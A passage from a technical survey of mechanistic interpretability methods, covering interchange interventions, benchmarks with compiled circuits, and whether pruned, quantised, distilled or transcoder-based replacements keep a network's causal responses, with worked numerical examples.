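Whether this network matches the algorithm depends on the definition. If only interventions on whole clusters have counterparts in the algorithm, swapping B alone is not covered, and the network still matches. Under Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction, setting B corresponds to doing nothing in the algorithm, so it should not change the output. It did, so the network does not match. The claim that A is the complete circuit requires this second definition.

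Gupta and colleagues' strict version of the training adds a penalty for such effects:

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\,L_V(b,s)\big)$$

Here V is a component outside the circuit, L_V(b, s) is the network's output after swapping V, and y_b is the correct answer for the base. A third term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs.

One comparison of ordinary and strict training used 16 compiled programs. After ordinary training, many components outside the circuit had substantial effects on the output. After strict training, swapping an outside component usually changed no answers, and swapping the most influential one changed 9% of answers.

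### InterpBench

InterpBench, released by Gupta and colleagues in 2024, is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit proposed for the IOI task. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they reached 100% on validation data for both IIA and its strict counterpart, the share of activation swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Most of the 69 models they added later scored slightly lower, generally 99.9% or more. The weights of InterpBench models look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the weights of Tracr models do.

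These scores cover swaps of one component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components at once with their average activations, accuracy on the 14 classification programs ranged from 63% to 100%. For the x-counting program described above, which is one of the other two, no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct fraction and 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1.

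Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to the unusual states that result from replacing many activations together. Another possibility is that outside components back each other up, so that swapping any one of them has no effect. To discourage such backups, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside components together when training the later models. The type of replacement also matters, since setting single outside components to zero had large effects in a few models, while replacing them one by one with averages had almost none.

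A network built from a program can pass every test it was trained on and still respond to other interventions in ways the program doesn't predict. Even so, its circuit is far more clearly separated from its other components than in a naturally trained network. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the published IOI circuit had larger effects than some components inside it.

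Strict training also often fails. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to 30 further programs from TracrBench to get more models with known circuits, but kept only 8. One program did not compile within the time limit, and the other 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. This check compared only outputs, so there is less evidence that the 8 remaining networks share their programs' causal structure than there is for InterpBench's main models.

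Tan and colleagues also found that InterpBench is less varied than its number of models suggests. They set aside 48 models because their circuits were identical to those of 8 others. Many of the programs apply one function, such as a cube, sine or square root, to each element. Such programs can share a circuit even though they compute different things, because "circuit" here refers only to which components are connected.

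### Two programs that detect "ab"

Compiled networks also let researchers vary the mechanism while holding outputs fixed. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) wrote two RASP programs that report whether the current token is b and the previous one is a. Both first fetch the previous token. The direct program then applies one joint rule to the two tokens, while the decomposed program computes two yes-or-no variables, "previous is a" and "current is b", and then combines them. Lžičař compiled both programs and ran the resulting networks on all 30 strings of a's and b's up to four letters long. The two networks agreed at all 98 positions in those strings.

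The programs imply that the networks should respond differently to some interventions. Suppose the input is "aa" and, just before the final rule runs, we overwrite the stored current token with b. The direct program's joint rule reads that token, so the program's answer changes from no to yes. The decomposed program has already computed that the current token is not b, and its final rule reads only the two yes-or-no variables, so its answer stays no.

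Lžičař's experiment tests whether interventions can identify the right variables inside each network, rather than comparing the two networks with each other in this way. At four intermediate steps, one in the direct network and three in the decomposed one, the compiler supplies the pair of directions that encode the variable. Lžičař removed that pair, which changed 17 of the 98 answers, and recorded how the logits moved. Lžičař then took various candidate pairs of directions, measured how the logits responded to slightly strengthening or weakening each direction, and tried to predict the recorded change from those responses. The prediction was fitted on three quarters of the strings and tested on the rest.

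The compiler's own pair of directions predicted the change with zero error, up to rounding. Every other pair of labelled directions had an error of at least 0.67, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. The best of 500 random pairs came much closer, with errors of 0.009 to 0.058, but never matched the compiler's pair.

This test favours the compiler's pair, since the response to be predicted came from removing that same pair. Lžičař also reports that the method failed to distinguish the compiler's pair at the step that writes the final output, where all 500 random pairs did as well. It also mostly failed when each candidate could mix its two directions freely instead of scaling each one separately: nearly all the random pairs then tied with the compiler's at three of the four intermediate steps. The right variables therefore stood out only under a particular family of interventions.

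Lžičař makes a similar theoretical argument by comparing two systems that add modulo 5, so that 3 + 4 = 2, and give identical probabilities for every answer. One has a separate table entry for each of the 25 pairs of inputs. Each entry has five logits, but adding the same amount to all five doesn't change the probabilities, so there are 25 × 4 = 100 independent ways to alter the system's predictions. The other system uses a single set of five logits, shifted to fit each sum, so it has only 4. The number depends on which parts of the system one is allowed to change, so one can't determine it from the outputs.

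Lžičař measured both numbers in trained networks and found the predicted values. But networks with random weights had the same values, so the values depend on the architecture and the permitted changes, not on anything the networks learned.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

With compiled networks, the two mechanisms are known from the start. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two trained networks work alike without first finding out how either one works. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

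Nobody can list every such network, so the test, called Congruity, uses a sample. It creates variants of each network by altering components that have no effect on the task, on the assumption that this leaves the algorithm unchanged. It then asks whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network, and asks the same about the second network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If s is the number of times, over n rounds, that a network is closer to its own variant, the score is

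$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Each round includes two comparisons. If the two networks work alike, a network should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

The first trial used networks with known algorithms. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written RASP programs solve this task by sorting the list, and two solve it by counting. Strict interchange intervention training produced 100 different networks for each program, all with at least 96% accuracy. Pairs of networks that followed the same program scored high. Pairs that followed different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network scored 0.01. The scores therefore distinguished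 individual algorithms and also reflected the broader similarity among those that sort.

The second trial used language models on the IOI task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this held generally, researchers could study a small model, such as the 160-million-weight Pythia, and apply the explanation to a larger one, such as the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia. But the 160-million-weight Pythia also scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 medium, and the reason is unclear. This trial is weaker evidence than the first because the circuits used as the standard of comparison are themselves results of interpretability research.

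A third trial compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it labels parts of speech. The score was 0.48 for tokens in general, and higher for full stops, other sentence-ending marks, and closing brackets. This fits the idea that predicting such tokens depends mostly on grammar, but there was no known answer to compare the score with.

Congruity uses interventions only to create the variants, then compares activations. According to the accompanying theorems, two networks whose activations differ greatly must have different interpretations, provided that the networks give similar outputs and that small changes in their components cause only small changes in the compared activations. Conversely, similar activations imply similar interpretations only if each interpretation is specific enough that all the networks implementing it resemble one another. A vague interpretation such as "solves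 the task somehow" covers very different networks, so a high score means little.

The choice of variants also determines how detailed the comparison between two networks is. If a researcher alters only components that have no effect on the task, the test checks whether the networks share a fairly specific mechanism. Allowing larger alterations makes the comparison looser. A high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm, so someone still has to interpret one of the networks and test that interpretation like any other.

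## Does a pruned network keep the original's responses?

Pruning shrinks a trained network by deleting some of its units. The surviving units come from the original, so the two networks have an obvious alignment, which a hand-written algorithm lacks. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, uses this alignment to treat pruned networks as simplified causal models. The state map keeps the activations of the surviving units and discards the rest. The intervention map pairs setting a surviving unit in the original with setting the same unit in the pruned network. Neither map is learned from the swaps, so the objection to flexible maps doesn't apply.

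### Folding a unit into the next layer

Suppose we fix a unit at 0.4. Its outgoing weights are 2 and −1, so it now always adds 0.8 to one unit in the next layer and −0.4 to another. We can add these amounts to the biases of those two units and delete the fixed unit. Biases of 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.9 and −0.1. In general, if $W_j$ lists the outgoing weights of unit j and c is its fixed value, the new biases are

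$$b' = b + c\,W_j$$

The result is an ordinary network with one unit fewer.

We can also replace the unit with a formula, such as 0.1 + 0.5p, where p is a surviving unit with outgoing weights 1 and 3. Folding in the formula then changes p's outgoing weights to 2 and 2.5, and the biases to 0.3 and 0.2.

Folding exactly reproduces the original network with that unit held at 0.4, but in the unaltered original the unit varies with the input. On an input where it would have been 0.6, folding the constant makes the next layer's totals wrong by −0.4 and 0.2. Folding by itself therefore doesn't show that the pruned network behaves like the original.

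We also cannot use the pruned network to find out what happens when the deleted unit is set to 0.9. Asiaee's intervention map covers only the surviving units, so this intervention has no counterpart in the pruned network.

### Scoring the units

There are about 6 × 10⁷⁵ ways to keep 128 units out of 256, so nobody can try them all. Asiaee instead estimates what each replacement would cost. If a unit has activation a on some example and we replace it with c, the change is δ = c − a. The estimated increase in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is

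$$Q = \text{average over examples of } \Big(g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\delta^2\Big)$$

where g is the slope of the loss as the activation changes and h is its curvature. Asiaee calls this the replacement risk. It is the start of a Taylor series, so it is most reliable for small changes. If the curvatures add up to more than zero, the constant with the lowest estimated cost is

$$c^* = \frac{\sum h\,a - \sum g}{\sum h}$$

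This is an average of the unit's activations that gives more weight to examples with high curvature, corrected for the overall slope.

Several known pruning rules follow from this formula under different assumptions. If the slope is zero on every example and the curvature is the same everywhere, the best constant is the unit's mean activation, and the error it introduces is proportional to the activation's variance. Variance-based pruning uses this ranking and deletes the units that vary least.

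Another option is to measure the squared change in the logits instead of the change in the loss. If the layer feeds the logits directly, the best constant is again the mean, and the cost is exactly

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\lVert W_j\rVert^2$$

or the variance times the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Suppose the unit in the folding example is 0.2 on half the inputs and 0.6 on the other half. Its mean is 0.4, its variance is 0.04, and its squared outgoing weights add up to 5, so this logit score is 0.2.

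Adding up the scores of several units can be misleading, because their errors may reinforce each other or cancel. Take two copies of that unit with the same outgoing weights. Deleting both gives an average squared error of 0.8 if they always rise and fall together, and zero if one always rises as the other falls. Their scores add up to 0.4 in both cases.

Such interactions were strong in a network that Asiaee trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In blocks of 32 units, the entries for pairs of different units accounted for 0.849 of the curvature matrix's overall size (its Frobenius norm). Deleting units in two rounds and recomputing the loss-based scores in between raised the IIA from 0.584 to 0.614.

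### From logit error to a guaranteed IIA

Asiaee also proves a lower bound on the IIA when the logit errors are small. After a swap, the original network's top logit leads the next one by a margin m. Suppose no logit in the pruned network is off by more than ε. At worst, the top logit is ε too low and the next one is ε too high, so the lead shrinks by 2ε. If m is greater than 2ε, both networks give the same answer.

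They can therefore disagree only if the margin is at most 2ε or some logit is off by more than ε. Let D be the expected squared logit error, summed over the logits. By Markov's inequality, a squared error that averages D can exceed ε² in at most a share D/ε² of cases. This gives

$$\mathrm{IIA} \ge 1 - \Pr(m \le 2\epsilon) - \frac{D}{\epsilon^2}$$

If every margin is at least γ, we can let ε approach γ/2. The middle term is then zero, and

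$$\mathrm{IIA} \ge 1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2}$$

With γ = 1, an error of D = 0.01 guarantees an IIA of at least 96%, while D = 0.25 guarantees nothing.

This formula gives a weaker guarantee than necessary. The answer changes only if the errors on two logits differ by at least γ, in which case their squares add up to at least γ²/2. Applying Markov's inequality to that sum gives a bound of 1 − 2D/γ², so D = 0.25 still guarantees 50%.

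The smallest margin, γ, is a harder problem because, among thousands of swaps, a few will probably have margins close to zero in the original. The longer formula can still be useful then. If 5% of swaps have a margin of 1 or less and D is 0.01, setting ε to 0.5 guarantees an IIA of at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 91%.

### What a swap changes

The D in these formulas is the error under the test swaps, so measuring it normally requires running them. The exception is when the pruned layer feeds the logits directly and a constant replaces each deleted unit, because then no swap among the kept units changes the logit error.

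Suppose the two totals in the folding example are the logits for answers A and B. The deleted unit would have had a value of 0.6 on the base input. One kept unit has outgoing weights −1 and 1, and its value is 0 on the base input and 0.7 on the source input.

| Value of the kept unit | Original's logits (A, B) | Pruned network's logits (A, B) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 1.3, −0.3 | 0.9, −0.1 | −0.4, 0.2 |
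| 0.7 (swapped in) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 | −0.4, 0.2 |

The swap leaves the deleted unit at its base value of 0.6 in the original, while the pruned network always uses 0.4. If S is the set of deleted units, the error is

$$\sum_{j \in S} W_j\,\big(c_j - a_j(\mathrm{base})\big)$$

which doesn't depend on any kept unit. We can therefore measure D on ordinary inputs. But the swap does change the margin. It reduces the original's lead for A from 1.6 to 0.2, and the error takes away 0.6, so the pruned network answers B.

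This no longer works if there are non-linear layers in between. Suppose the same totals first pass through ReLU. On the unaltered base, the second total is −0.3 in the original network and −0.1 in the pruned one. ReLU turns both into zero, which removes the error of 0.2. After the swap, the second total is 0.4 in the original and 0.6 in the pruned network. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the error remains. If a later weight multiplies it by 100, it becomes an error of 20 that a test on the unaltered input could not have revealed.

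Formulas cause a different problem, even in the last layer. Suppose two units always have the same value and the next layer adds them. We can delete one and double the other's outgoing weight without changing any output. Now suppose both units are 1 on the base input and 5 on the source input, and we replace only the surviving unit's base value with its source value. The original gives 5 + 1 = 6, but the pruned network gives 10. If we instead replace both units' values in the original, both networks give 10. The pruned network is therefore wrong here only under Asiaee's intervention map, which pairs each surviving unit only with the same unit in the original.

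### Results for image classifiers

Asiaee pruned the 256-unit layer just before the logits in the CIFAR-10 network. Each test swapped each kept unit with probability 0.5. The table gives the average IIA after pruning, without retraining.

| How units were chosen and replaced | 75% kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit score, means | 0.858 | 0.675 | 0.483 |
| Variance, means | 0.850 | 0.666 | 0.456 |
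| Loss-based score, jointly fitted constants | 0.720 | 0.582 | 0.455 |
| Random choice | 0.723 | 0.538 | 0.378 |
| Linear formulas | 0.388 | 0.282 | 0.217 |

After half the units are removed, even the best pruning method yields a network whose predictions differ from the original's on about a third of swaps. The logit error doesn't depend on the swap here, so IIA, the rate at which the two networks agree under swaps, is lower than their agreement on unaltered images only to the extent that swaps reduce the margins.

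The logit score's lead over variance-based pruning is within the variation between runs, at least with 75% or 50% of units kept. Asiaee compared the methods on ten MNIST networks with half the units kept. The logit score's IIA lead of 0.006 could have been chance, but its KL divergence was 0.031 lower, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The logit score also did better when computed from unrepresentative data. When Asiaee computed the CIFAR-10 scores from 2,000 images of only five classes and tested on all ten, its divergence was 0.480, compared with 0.599 for variance.

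The loss-based score uses more information but does no better than random choice when 75% of units are kept. It estimates each unit's effect on the loss separately, and interactions between units make those estimates unreliable. Asiaee attributes the poor results of linear formulas partly to overfitting. The example of the two identical units suggests another cause, since even a perfectly fitted formula can respond wrongly to these swaps. But linear formulas aren't always worse than constants. On an MNIST network with only 64 of 512 units kept, they scored about 0.05 higher in IIA and 6 percentage points higher in accuracy, though they raised the KL divergence by 1.18.

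A pruned network can stay accurate on ordinary inputs while its IIA falls. Asiaee trained small networks to compute a logical formula that is true when exactly one of "x1 and x2" and "x3 or x4" is true. The pruned networks, which kept 16 of 64 units chosen by logit score, answered 98.7% of test inputs correctly but matched the originals on only 81.4% of swaps. The swaps compared the pruned networks with the originals, not with the formula, so they don't show whether either kind stores "x1 and x2" as a variable, though Asiaee concludes that the method recovers the formula's structure.

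### The same function on a different scale

The two scoring rules differ much more when units have very different scales. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation becomes ten times larger, but the network computes the same function.

In the folding example, the unit's variance rises from 0.04 to 4, while the sum of its squared outgoing weights falls from 5 to 0.05. Their product is still 0.2, so the logit score doesn't change. But the variance is a hundred times larger, so variance-based pruning may now keep this unit in place of another.

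Asiaee rescaled every unit in the pruned layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, then compared which half of the units each rule kept before and after. The overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. On the CIFAR-10 network, it was 1.000 for the logit score and 0.346 for variance. Two random halves would overlap by about 0.333, so variance was hardly better than chance at keeping the same units after rescaling.

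The rescaling also affected how well the pruned networks matched the original's responses. With half the units kept, the logit score's lead in IIA over variance-based pruning grew from 0.009 to 0.131. Variance-based pruning then scored about 0.54, the same as random choice.

The rescaling was artificial and extreme, and the two rules performed about equally well on the networks as trained. The result is important mainly in principle. If two networks respond identically to every corresponding intervention, a rule for finding the units that matter should select the same units in both.

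### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Engineers usually retrain a network after pruning it, which can hide differences between pruning methods. Asiaee pruned the last feed-forward layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer that classifies images, and then trained the model for ten more passes through the data. After this retraining, the models pruned by all six methods had accuracies within 0.7 percentage points of the unpruned model's 84.62%, whether they kept 75%, 50% or 25% of the layer's units. The highest accuracy, 85.30%, came from keeping a randomly chosen 25% of the units.

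Most of these methods hardly needed the extra training. Random choice and three of the scoring rules had already left the model with accuracies between 83.2% and 84.6%, so that layer seems to matter little for this task. Linear formulas had left the model with only 2.6% to 4.4% accuracy, but it still recovered with the extra training.

Asiaee did not measure IIA on this transformer, so the recovered accuracy doesn't show that the pruned models respond to interventions as the original did. Fine-tuning can also introduce new differences, because it changes the weights around the surviving units, and a unit in the same position may end up with a different function.

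### Surviving heads with the wrong effect

A component's effect can also change without retraining. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways and examined the 26 attention heads in the published circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The original model preferred the right name in 94.8% of sentences. Deleting the 30% of feed-forward neurons with the smallest incoming weights left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two names.

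After pruning, the heads that normally copy the right name to the output attended to the wrong one. One of them put 65% of its attention on the subject and 5% on the indirect object. The heads still copied, but pruning had changed the information that reached them. Checking only whether the circuit's parts had survived would not have revealed the problem.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was also a poor guide. It rose from 11.5 to 74.6 in this model and to 140.1 in one that had lost a random 30% of its attention heads, yet the second model chose the right name twice as often.

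Accuracy on the IOI task itself reveals this failure, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka say that accuracy tests cannot detect such failures. They attribute the damage to pruning the largest neurons, but the procedure they describe removes the smallest. They also set the deleted neurons to zero, and folding the neurons' mean activations into the biases instead might have prevented some of the damage.

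### Compensation by other heads

Other components can hide damage from the output altogether. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied this in Pythia models, again on the IOI task. They silenced attention heads that retrieve the right name, which removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 from the logit difference. In the model with 410 million weights, the logit difference nevertheless rose by 0.067.

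This is partly because other heads normally lower the score of whichever name the model is about to predict. Disabling the retrieval heads weakens that prediction, so these suppressing heads subtract less. Backup heads also add more to the right name's score. When Gupta and colleagues held the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their values from the undamaged model, the logit difference fell by 0.728, nearly the full amount. The damaged model had therefore matched the original's output only while the compensating heads were left alone.

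Larger models compensated less. In a model with 12 billion weights, similar damage reduced the logit difference by 0.581 even when the other heads could adjust. So even if a small model tolerates pruning, a larger one may not.

### Quantised networks

Quantisation reduces the resources needed to run a network by storing its numbers less precisely. With four bits, for example, each number can take only 16 values. It keeps every unit, so every intervention on the original has an obvious counterpart in the quantised network. This makes quantised networks convenient for swap tests, but most of the available evidence comes from other kinds of test.

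Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis after rounding only the retrieval heads' weights to four bits. About 55% of the lost contribution appeared in the output of the 410-million-weight model, compared with 91% in the 12-billion-weight model. So rounding, too, can do more damage inside a small model than is visible in its output.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, patched activations from a full-precision Llama-3.1 8B into quantised versions of it. They used factual questions that the original answered correctly and the 4-bit version got wrong. In the 4-bit model, restoring an early layer's activation at the last word of the question's subject substantially raised the probability of the right answer, so the later layers could evidently still use a correct signal. Setting activations to zero also showed that the 4-bit model depended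 on the same positions and layers as the original, though less strongly.

The 2-bit model hardly responded to the same repair. More than 30% of the values that switch its feed-forward neurons on or off had changed sign, and its most active neurons were mostly different ones. The 4-bit model seems to perform roughly the same computation as the original, with more noise, while the 2-bit model no longer does. These experiments tested one kind of repair on one kind of task, so they don't establish that the 4-bit model would match the original under swaps in general.

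Comparing activations reveals damage even at higher precision. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used a fixed sparse autoencoder to compare Gemma-2 2B with its quantised versions. At seven bits, perplexity improved by 5.6%, yet 18.7% of the active features had a correlation of 0.9 or lower with their values in the original. At six bits, 48.7% did. No feature's correlation fell below 0.5 at either precision, so the features were degraded but not lost. Duan did not test interventions, and a degraded feature may still have the right effect on later layers.

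A good score on one kind of intervention may also be a poor guide to how well a model will tolerate quantisation. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared nine ways of choosing which components to keep at higher precision while reducing the other weights to three bits. Choices that scored well when researchers set components to zero also tended to preserve more of the model's performance, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation between scores under activation swaps and preserved performance was 0.23, which could easily be chance. Nine methods are too few for firm conclusions. The difference may arise because rounding weakens a component's signal and zeroing removes it, while a swap replaces it with a different, equally strong signal.

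### Distilled networks

In distillation, a smaller network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The two may not share any units, so researchers first have to work out which parts correspond. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) matched parts of GPT-2 with parts of its student, DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers. They studied both models on the task of continuing a sequence of numbers scattered through a text.

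They found heads with similar roles in both models and disabled each by replacing its activations with averages from corrupted inputs. The table shows how much of the logit difference disappeared.

| Role of the head | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves numbers to the last position | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the next number | 35% | 78% |

Predictions based on the student would overestimate the effect of disabling a head in the teacher by a factor of about two. Haskins and Adams attribute the difference to the student's lack of backup heads. The student also had one feed-forward layer that did the work of two in the teacher, and it had no counterpart to a head that detects repeated items. Researchers could reduce the mismatch by pairing a student's component with a group of components in the teacher, as with the two identical units above.

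Training on outputs puts little pressure on a student network to copy its teacher's internal structure. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, trained a Llama model with one billion weights to imitate one with eight billion on a task that required tracking which object is in which box. They paired attention heads from the two models that mattered about equally to their own model's performance, then used patching to measure how strongly each head affected the answer. Before training, the rank correlation between the effects of paired heads was 0.18. Training the student's circuit heads on the teacher's outputs raised it only to 0.27.

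Wadhwa and colleagues then added a second training goal, which pushed paired heads to represent similarities between inputs in the same way. The correlation rose to 0.55, and accuracy from 73% to 77%. When they paired the heads at random, accuracy fell to 58%, below the student's 68% before any training. The added goal compares activations without swapping them. Interchange intervention training, which directly penalises mismatched responses, might bring the student closer to the teacher, but it would also need a reliable pairing of their components.

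## Do sparse replacement models respond as the language model does?

A sparse replacement model is larger than the original, unlike a pruned network, because its sparsely active layers are much wider than the feed-forward layers they replace. Researchers accept the extra size because the units in these layers, called features, are more likely than single neurons to respond to something a person can name.

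Such a layer, called a transcoder, receives the same input as a feed-forward layer and is trained to predict that layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and used transcoders to study a circuit in the much smaller GPT-2 small.

### Cross-layer transcoders

At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature contribute to several layers. A feature in their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have the activations

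$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big)$$

where JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The predicted output of layer ℓ adds up what the features in that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

Training reduces the squared error of these predictions, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest version for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

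Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by keeping the language model's attention layers and replacing every feed-forward output with the transcoder's prediction. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Small errors also build up, because each one changes the input to later features, and the transcoder was trained only on the original's activations, not on the slightly wrong ones that its own errors produce.

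Results on other prompts can look much better. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights matched it on 98.7% of tokens in the study's own prompts. The paper concludes from this that a poor replacement doesn't explain why a certain kind of circuit didn't show up in the small model. The match doesn't establish this, since a replacement can produce the same tokens through a different computation.

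A transcoder can also reproduce activations closely and still disrupt the layers that use them. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained transcoders with a bridging loss, an extra term that helps their outputs work with later layers. Without this term, the reconstruction error stayed very low, but the output probabilities moved further from the target model's when transcoder layers replaced the originals. This increase in divergence was largest when transcoder layers replaced the model's final layers.

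### Exact agreement on one prompt

A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, along with the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide the residual stream.
2. Fix both at the recorded values in the replacement model.
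3. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the original's feed-forward output, and add the difference back as a constant error term.

The result exactly reproduces all the original's activations and logits on that prompt. The only non-linear steps left are the features' thresholds, so a feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation times a fixed weight. Ameisen and colleagues draw these effects as an attribution graph, which shows how active features lead from the prompt to the output.

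This exact agreement is not evidence that the two models work alike, because step 3 would produce it for any transcoder. As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss. Suppose a feed-forward layer computes 3x and its transcoder computes 2x + 1. On a prompt where x is 2, the layer outputs 6 and the transcoder outputs 5, so the error term is 1. The local model therefore computes 2x + 2, which also gives 6. If we then change x to 3, the layer outputs 9 and the local model outputs 8. With a transcoder that always outputs zero, the error term would be 6, so the local model would still match the layer on the prompt, but it would also output 6 after the change.

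Fixing the attention patterns also removes part of the mechanism. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to "Sally" in the output. It doesn't explain why the head attended there, and the local model can't predict how an edit would change where the head attends.

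### Perturbing features

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the local model may use different mechanisms than the language model, and they test this by changing features and comparing the effects. One test uses Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. In the attribution graph, one path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When they set the features for "ends in 6" to the negative of their usual values, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for "ends in 9" produced 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer each path controls, but it was less reliable for predicting the resulting digit.

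*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features in these experiments come from the transcoder, but researchers observe the effect in the original model's output. This is useful because it tests the transcoder's account against the original model rather than against the transcoder itself. The tests are still lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features together, tried different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, and then checked whether the output moved in the expected direction. They also held the original model's attention patterns fixed.

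They ran a more systematic test on the graphs for 20 prompts, disabling each feature in turn and measuring how much the activation of each later feature changed in the original model. They predicted each change by adding up the strengths of all the paths between the two features in the graph. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72.

This figure somewhat overstates the graphs' accuracy. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is calculated by multiplying by known weights, so the experiment can hardly contradict it. Ameisen and colleagues say that only the indirect effects, which pass through other features, really test the graph. The comparison also ignores signs, so it can't show whether a graph correctly distinguishes features that strengthen each other from features that suppress each other.

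### How the errors grow

The broadest test applies the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compares the effects at every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues changed the residual stream at a single token along the direction a feature reads, along a random direction, or by altering an earlier feature. They consider the last kind of change closest to what happens in normal operation. At each layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations to isolate the effect of the change.

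One layer after the intervention, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Both numbers would be the same if the predicted effect were the right size but pointed 37 degrees away from the actual one. That is far better than chance, since random directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles, but it is a substantial error after only one layer.

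The discrepancies then compound. The predicted direction gets worse gradually, while the predicted size can become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation is the cause. The original model divides a larger residual stream by a larger number, which restrains its growth, but the local model keeps the divisor fixed. They conclude that predictions are reasonably good for effects a few layers away but much worse many layers away.

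Larger transcoders reconstructed the original model's activations better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effects and considerably worse at predicting their size. Transcoders that write only to their own layer predicted direction about as well as those that also write to other layers. Their error was smaller one layer after the intervention, but in the largest of these transcoders the error then grew slightly faster.

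The name a researcher gives to a feature is an even weaker guide. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related words. When asked for the colour of grass, the model activates both. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other changes nothing. The second feature connects to later features for the numerical colour codes used in web design, and suppressing it makes the model give the code for blue when asked for the code for green.

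Anthropic's researchers then tested whether such connections help to predict the effects of interventions. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.446 when given the texts and words associated with each feature, and 0.355 when also given the later features each one connects to. The connections improved its predictions but left them far from reliable.

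### A feature that the target lacks

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that its target doesn't have. The target takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learns almost exactly these neurons.

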